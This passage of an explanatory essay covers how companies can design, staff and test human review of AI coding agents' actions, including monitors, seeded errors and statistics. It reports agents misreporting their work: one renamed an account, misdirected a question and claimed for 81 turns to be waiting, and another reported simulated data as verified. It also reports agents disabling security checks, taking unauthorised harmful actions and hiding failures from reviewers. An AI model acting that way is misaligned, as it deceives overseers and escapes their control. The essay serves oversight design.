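A warning takes less effort than an exercise, but it doesn't identify which outputs are wrong. Its wording also matters. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute gave people in a medical task the AI's error rate, presented either as its accuracy or as its risk of error. Emphasising the risk did more to keep people from adopting the AI's bias.

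### Planted errors with feedback

Airport baggage screeners look for weapons that almost never appear. Many X-ray machines therefore use threat image projection, software that occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who report the threat immediately see a message that it was fictional, and those who let the bag pass see a message that they missed it. Screeners thus see targets more often, and their employer learns how many they catch.

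Laboratory experiments show why this might help. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools among other objects. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe's group concluded that people were less willing to report rare targets, but could distinguish them from other objects equally well. Several attempts to correct this failed, but a short burst of practice with frequent targets and full feedback gave people a better threshold for reporting targets, which they kept while targets were rare and they got no feedback.

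The benefit of threat image projection is harder to prove. Real bombs are so rare that no airport can measure whether its screeners find more of them. Counting how many fictional weapons they catch is an imperfect substitute, because screeners may learn to recognise the software's images or the odd way they sit in a bag.

Suppose a team reviews 1,000 transcripts a day, of which 10 contain a dangerous reply. Adding 100 transcripts with known dangerous replies would raise the base rate from 1 to 10 percent. If the figures from the tool search applied here, the team would catch 8.4 of the 10 real dangerous replies instead of 7, but it would read a tenth more transcripts and raise more false alarms. Short practice sessions before a shift might produce much of the same improvement with fewer planted transcripts.

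Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors, which they call canaries, in the output of AI agents. If a reviewer misses one, the employer could respond with a break, a change of task or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues did not test this proposal. In Anthropic's study, researchers planted only one dangerous command per session, which can measure whether people are paying attention but not train them. Testing the proposal would require planting many such commands, giving reviewers feedback, and then counting the other errors they catch.

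Planted commands must not run, and a reviewer who escalates a planted transcript must learn it was fictional before anyone contacts emergency services. The planted errors also have to change over time and include omissions, or reviewers will learn to spot only old, obvious mistakes.

### Shorter shifts and second readers

EU rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images at a time, followed by at least 10 minutes away from the images. This fits Mackworth's experiments on long watches, but people don't tire equally in every job. In England's breast screening programme, two readers examine each mammogram. In a trial with almost 1.2 million women, which Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues published in 2016, the second reader went through each batch in reverse order so that the two readers would not be tired for the same images. This made no difference to the number of cancers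 they found. A company should therefore check its own catch rates by time of day before copying the airport rule.

A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers tend to miss different errors. If each catches 60 percent of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84 percent. But if both read the same reassuring summary, they may miss the same errors, and the second reviewer then adds little. The second reviewer should at least not see the first one's decision, and could read the raw trace if the first read the summary.

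Second readings take up reviewers' time, but they can be limited to the riskiest cases. Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) reported a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women in which an AI sent most mammograms to one reader and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. Readers in the AI-supported group found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for standard double reading, with 44 percent fewer readings. The marks may account for some of the extra detections. An agent monitor could divide work in the same way if its risk scores are good, but any serious error it scored as low-risk would get only one reader.

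### Do agents wear down the people who oversee them?

These remedies depend on an attentive reviewer also having the skill to judge the work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents erodes that skill. People who delegate their work have fewer occasions to look for evidence and weigh alternatives, so they become worse at judging the agent's work and approve more of it. If a developer then trains the next model on those approvals, the model may learn, without anyone intending it, to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful review harder still. If an agent could predict which work its overseer won't inspect, it might also confine its failures to that work.

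Some evidence supports the step involving loss of skill, but the full loop is a hypothesis. The loop also depends on developers treating approval as a sign of good work without checking it against an independent measure.

Mitchell and colleagues argue against expecting people to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. People may well adapt if they find out what they missed, but in ordinary work they often don't find out.

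Some of the best evidence on fading skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to detect growths in the bowel. Doctors working without the AI found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study did not assign doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

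Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument. If the same holds for programmers, those who supervise agents may still write tidy functions but lose track of how the whole system fits together, and they need that knowledge to judge an agent's plan.

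Mitchell and colleagues therefore want overseers to do their underlying task regularly without AI. The developer could fix one bug a week by hand, and the transcript reviewer could judge a batch without scores or highlights. This practice reduces output, but it also shows the employer how well people perform alone, which is one of the conditions needed to judge a display. It is not known how much practice is enough for people who oversee AI.

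Mitchell and colleagues also propose monitoring the reviewers. If review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, or if a reviewer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise, attention may be slipping. These signals are easy to collect but unreliable. Johnson's high-stakes group took longer and still accepted more errors. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behavior just to score well. For example, a reviewer who knows that quick approvals look bad can leave the window open while reading something else.

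Their last group of measures concerns the job itself. Employers should stop rewarding volume of output, choose overseers who know the subject, and not let people give approvals they benefit from. The developer's approval prompt breaks that last condition by design, because she wants the agent to finish so that she can get back to her test.

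## Building and testing a monitoring tool

Suppose a software company's coding agents take 20,000 actions a day. An automated monitor flags some of them, and six engineers take turns reviewing these between their own programming tasks. Their current screen shows a raw command and the agent's explanation of it, and the company wants a better tool. Whether the new tool works will depend largely on what happens before anyone designs a screen.

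### Decide which actions reach a person

There is a strong case for letting the monitor handle routine approvals. Nearly all routine commands are harmless, a program doesn't tire, and in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the automated check blocked most of the dangerous commands that people had approved. Each routine prompt also uses attention that the reviewer may need for a serious one later.

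The case for keeping people involved in irreversible or high-stakes actions requires only that they miss different dangers than the monitor does. They don't have to be better than the monitor at spotting danger, and nobody has shown that they are. Zanolini (2026) found in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* that monitors sharing a base model or a source of evidence can fail together. A monitor that shares either with the agent it watches probably misses some of what the agent misses. An engineer may have information that neither program has, such as what her colleague meant by "clean up the old tables".

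Someone also has to answer for the decision. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate activity, so a company has to assign it to particular people and train them. They warn that a badly designed arrangement creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. An engineer who has ten seconds and only a raw command to go on is in that position, because she is recorded as the approver even though the monitor's output has in effect determined her decision.

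People sometimes stop what technical safeguards let through. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Incident Report* in 2026, after agents under test took harmful actions that nobody had authorised. The report credits a human reviewer with refusing a malicious code change.

A workable rule for the company is to ask whether it could undo the action.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Who decides |
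|---|---|---|
| Edit a file inside the project | Yes, from the version history | Agent, with a log |
| Install a software package | Usually | Monitor |
| Delete files in a shared folder | Only if there is a backup | Monitor if there is a backup, otherwise a person |
| Change the live customer database | Often not | Person |
| Send a message or publish code outside the company | No | Person |
| Widen the agent's own permissions | Yes, but later checks are weaker until then | Person |

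The shared folder example suggests an easy way to reduce reviewers' workload. If the software makes a backup before every deletion, most deletions no longer need human review. The monitor should still check the actions that people do review, since the monitor and the reviewer may catch different errors.

### How much review a reliability target needs

The company could also send people whatever the agent itself seems unsure about. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, worked out how much review such a rule would take. Sixteen AI systems answered 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated how confident they were. The rule accepted answers above a confidence threshold and sent the others to a clinician. The share of cases that end up right is then

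R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that the reviewer gets right.

The researchers used half the cases to choose a threshold for each system, then tested that threshold unchanged on the other half. To pass, a system and its reviewers together had to be right in at least 76 percent of cases, with a margin for chance. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own but needed different amounts of review.

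| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Right without any review | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Cases sent to review | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Lowest h at which the rule still passes | 67.7% | 80.5% |

Sonnet needed less review partly because its stated confidence was a better guide to its errors. But the size of the gap is also partly due to chance. A threshold can only fall at a confidence level that the system states, so some systems have to send many more cases to review than the target requires. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were also equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide, yet Qwen needed review of 61.9 percent of cases and MiniMax 33.9 percent. A company should use this study's method but not rely on its percentages.

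No clinicians reviewed cases in the study, either. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that h was 90 percent. When they assumed 80 percent instead, the share of cases sent to review, averaged across all systems and a range of targets, rose from 53.0 to 76.3 percent. The formula also treats h as fixed, but real reviewers would probably perform worse with about 44 percent more cases to read.

The assumed 90 percent may be too high. By a rough calculation from the paper's figures, Sonnet was right in about 55 percent of the cases its threshold sent to review. Suppose reviewers left 95 percent of those right answers alone and corrected 39 percent of the wrong ones, the share of silent defects that programmers fixed in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. Then h would be about 70 percent, just enough for Sonnet's rule and too low for GPT-5.4's. Medical records and Python exercises are too different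 for this to be a forecast, but it is a good reason to measure h before hiring anyone based on an assumed value.

A coding agent's right answer may not be good enough if the agent broke a rule to reach it. In 21.9 percent of the hospital runs, the system broke a rule of the investigation in a way that should have disqualified the result, sometimes while still reaching the right verdict. Counting those runs as failures raised the average review share from 53.0 to 69.8 percent. Similarly, a coding agent can fix a bug by switching off a security check, and a confidence score for the fix won't reveal that.

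### Choose what the reviewer sees

Suppose an engineer has asked an agent to remove database tables that nobody has used for a year, and the agent proposes to delete one called "orders_old". The current screen shows the deletion command and the agent's claim that the table is obsolete. The reviewer would have to look in the database to check this claim.

A better card would start with the requirement in the engineer's own words, "remove tables that nobody has used for a year." Below that, it would show the database's record that the table was last read three days ago by the billing program, with a link to that line of the record. The reviewer could then see within seconds that the deletion breaks the requirement. The agent's explanation can stay on the card, but at the bottom, because a fluent case for deleting the table is more likely to persuade the reviewer than to inform her.

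The record of a run often contains evidence of an error before the run fails. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and found such evidence in 72 percent of them. In 88 percent of those runs, no agent acted on it. Sometimes an agent mentioned the problem and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. These percentages are approximate because an AI model annotated the runs. In 59 percent of the runs where humans had labelled the decisive mistake, the model placed the start of the error within one step of it.

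Wang and colleagues also describe a run that shows why the evidence should come from somewhere other than the agent's own reports. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A display built from the agent's messages would have shown an agent waiting for a slow colleague, whereas the chat system's log would have shown that the account had been renamed and the question had gone to the wrong person.

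On long jobs, the card needs to include steps from much earlier in the run. In the runs with human labels, errors typically began about a fifth of the way through. In the short runs they usually surfaced about five steps later, so the last ten steps would normally include the mistake. In the long runs the typical gap was 18 steps, so a card with only the last ten would usually omit the step where the error began. For "orders_old", a second link should open the step at which the agent concluded that the table was obsolete. Software that identifies this step can choose the wrong one, which is another reason to put the database record first.

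A "refuse" button alone may not be enough, because an agent that still thinks the table is obsolete may look for another way to delete it. Agents in the failed runs responded to trouble 34 times, usually by trying again or changing the plan, but never fully removed the mistaken belief or faulty state. The reviewer should therefore be able to correct the belief ("billing reads this table") or stop the whole job. Returning the agent to an earlier point would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it.

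The channel that delivers the evidence also needs protection. Ditz and colleagues treat the overseer's software as a target for attack and point out that an attacker can manipulate explanations to hide why a model did something. If the agent can write to the log that supplies the card's data, the overseer can trust the card only as much as the agent.

What reviewers want from such a tool only partly overlaps with this list. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* in which four groups of three people checked an AI's grading of student tests and then designed their ideal screen on paper. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the AI's typical mistakes or focused on borderline cases. They asked for a clear description of their role, insight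 into what the AI could do and how it decided, a way to make a meaningful contribution, and contact with other reviewers.

Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with research on what makes a job satisfying to produce twelve design considerations. They did not measure how many grading errors people caught, and the displays people like best have often done badly on that measure. Some of the requests are still sensible and easy to meet. The card could state exactly which decision the reviewer is making, a weekly page could list the agents' recent mistakes, and each reviewer could see what happened after a refusal. Participants also enjoyed picking the tests that were easy and pleasant to grade, but this would be a poor way to choose which agent actions to check.

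The time limit may also have contributed to the frustration. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each, which no display design could make up for.

### Set an alert budget from reviewers' hours

It is safer to base the monitor's threshold on the hours reviewers have, because a threshold chosen without considering them may produce more alerts than reviewers can check carefully. The six engineers can each spare two hours a day, or 720 minutes in total. In a trial run, engineers who opened the links and checked the evidence took about six minutes per case, so the team can handle 120 cases a day. The time per case should be measured with people who were told to be thorough, because reviewers with a busy queue skip checks, which lowers the average.

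Of the 120 places, the company sets aside 12 for seeded errors and 12 for randomly chosen actions that the monitor did not flag, which leaves 96 for alerts. If alerts averaged 96 a day, the team would be over its limit on nearly half of all days. With an average of 80 and alerts that arrive independently, it would be over on about 4 percent of days. Real alerts come in bursts, for instance when one agent gets stuck in a loop, so the company should check the 4 percent estimate against its own logs and may need a lower average.

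About 30 actions a day belong to classes that a person always reviews. That leaves 50 reviews a day for actions the monitor flags, so the company sets the threshold to flag 0.25 percent of the 20,000 daily actions. When the queue overflows, irreversible actions wait until the next day, and the monitor blocks the other flagged actions and prompts the agent to find another way. Reviewers should not work faster to clear the queue, because 300 alerts a day would leave them only a little over two minutes for each case.

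The 12 random unflagged actions checked each day add up to 3,000 over 250 working days. If none of them turns out to be harmful, the true rate among unflagged actions could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or 20 harmful actions a day. (A standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit at three divided by the number checked.) Random checks can reveal that the monitor is missing some common kind of problem, but they can't show that it catches rare ones. To test that, the company has to send seeded errors through the monitor as well as to the reviewers. If the monitor flags 85 percent of them and reviewers catch 80 percent of those flagged, the whole system catches 68 percent.

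### Test the card with seeded errors

The company now has to find out whether the new card beats the old screen. Suppose reviewers catch 60 percent of seeded errors with the old screen, and the company would consider 80 percent worth the cost of the change. The number of seeded errors it needs for each display is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance, called its power, of detecting a difference that does. With 0.6 and 0.8, the first part is 7.84, the bracket is 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40, and the squared difference is 0.04. The result is 78.4, so about 80 seeded errors per display.

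The formula assumes that every judgement is independent. Ten judgements by one careful engineer are not, because she will tend to catch most of them, and ten by a careless one will mostly be misses. When separate groups use the two displays and each reviewer judges m seeded errors, the company must multiply n by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ measures how alike one reviewer's results are. A ρ of 0.1 corresponds to reviewers whose true catch rates typically differ from the average by about 15 percentage points. With ten errors each, the multiplier is 1.9.

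| Catch rates to tell apart | Seeded errors per display, each judged by a different person | Ten errors per reviewer, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | 30 | 55 |
| 60% and 80% | 80 | 150 |
| 80% and 90% | 200 | 370 |
| 60% and 70% | 350 | 670 |

A team of six is too small to split into two groups of 15, but every engineer can use both displays, so that differences between engineers largely cancel out. The company prepares 80 seeded errors. Three engineers see the first half of the errors on the old screen and the second half on the new card, and the other three do the reverse. Each error goes to one engineer from each trio. That makes 80 judgements per display, and at 12 a day across the team, the test takes 14 working days. Both displays have to show the same errors, because some are much harder to catch than others. The engineers should get no feedback on seeded errors until the test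 is over, or they will warn each other. A test with six people can show that the card works for this team, but not how well a new recruit would do with it.

A senior engineer should first confirm that a careful person could detect each seeded error from the card and its links. The best source of errors, including omissions, is the company's own incidents. A company without such a list could borrow a rough mix from Wang and colleagues, who traced 42 percent of failures to wrong decisions made with adequate information, 26 percent to invented facts or results, and 11 percent to misread or ignored observations. But almost none of their runs changed anything outside the agents' own workspace, so the company would have to add destructive actions itself.

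During the same 14 days, about 1,120 real cases pass through the queue, or 560 per display. If the senior engineer rechecks every refusal, these cases also reveal false alarms. The sample is large enough to detect a rise in refusals of harmless actions from 10 percent to about 16 percent.

Besides checking that the new card beats the old screen, the company should set a minimum in advance, say a catch rate of at least 70 percent, and decide how sure it wants to be that the card meets it. Suppose it requires the lower 95 percent limit for the true rate to be at least 70 percent. If reviewers catch 64 of 80 seeded errors, the observed rate is 80 percent and the lower limit is about 71, so the card passes, but it would fail if they caught 63. This rule is strict. A card with a true rate of exactly 80 percent would fail more than two times in five, and the company would need about 120 seeded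 errors to give such a card an 80 percent chance of passing. A looser rule would be more likely to pass a card whose true rate is below the minimum. GLM-5.2, one of the systems that Chatrath and colleagues tested, reached an estimated 76.2 percent against a target of 76 but failed because its lower limit was 72.5.

The test also needs errors that were not used to design the card. Across the range of targets in the hospital study, 95 percent of the frozen rules passed on new cases when the researchers had aimed five points above the target, but only 46 percent passed when they had aimed at the target itself. Similarly, if a designer adjusts a card until reviewers catch the practice errors, the results on those errors will overstate how well reviewers catch new ones.

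Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An overall catch rate doesn't account for severity, so a card that catches every misplaced file but only half of the deleted databases could pass the overall test. The company should therefore report the most damaging errors separately.

### Readings that should cause a redesign

After the launch, the company keeps planting 12 errors a day, but now gives reviewers feedback on them. It collects 80 judgements about every seven working days. It also asks reviewers to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 on a sample of cases that includes those with planted errors. These triggers assume a card that reached 80 percent in the test, with 10 percent false alarms.

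| Reading | Trigger | First thing to change |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught | 56 or fewer of the last 80 | The card, or the number of alerts |
| Severe errors caught | Two misses of the same kind in a month | Evidence on the card for that kind of error |
| Harmless actions refused | 16% or more in a month | The stated requirement, which may be too vague |
| Median review time | Under three minutes, half the careful time | The number of alerts |
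| Confidence after missing an error | Rises while the catch rate does not | Ticks, summaries and anything else that reassures |

If the true catch rate is still 80 percent, a result of 56 or fewer will occur by chance about once a year, and the company can accept that many false triggers. The trigger for severe errors isn't based on a similar calculation, because there will be too few severe errors for statistics, and two missed deletions of live data are worth investigating anyway.

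Catch rate and false alarms are most useful together. If both fall, reviewers have probably become more reluctant to refuse anything, and a reminder or a short practice session may be enough. If the catch rate falls while false alarms stay the same or rise, reviewers are getting worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, and the card is the more likely cause. The agents may have started making a kind of mistake that the card shows no evidence of.

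Confidence is a poor measure of success because, as Dissanayake and colleagues found, even a good team will often feel sure about its misses. A change in confidence can still be a useful warning. A new feature should worry the company if it makes people surer without helping them catch more problems, as the last Magentic-UI display did.

The reviewers can't spot most of these changes because each sees one case at a time. Someone else should be responsible for the readings, with the authority to change the card, the threshold or the agents' permissions and to decide when to repeat the acceptance test. Chatrath and colleagues suggest recalculating from existing records if only the target or the cost of review has changed, but running everything again after a material change to the agent, its tools or the kind of work it does. A company that adopts a new model every few months would therefore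 need a new 14-day test each time, with fresh seeded errors.

Some kinds of action may fail every test, whatever the card shows. The company can then make these actions reversible, for example by having agents change a copy of the database that an engineer later merges, or it can stop allowing agents to take them. Keeping the approval prompt would only make an engineer responsible for decisions that she has no real chance of getting right.
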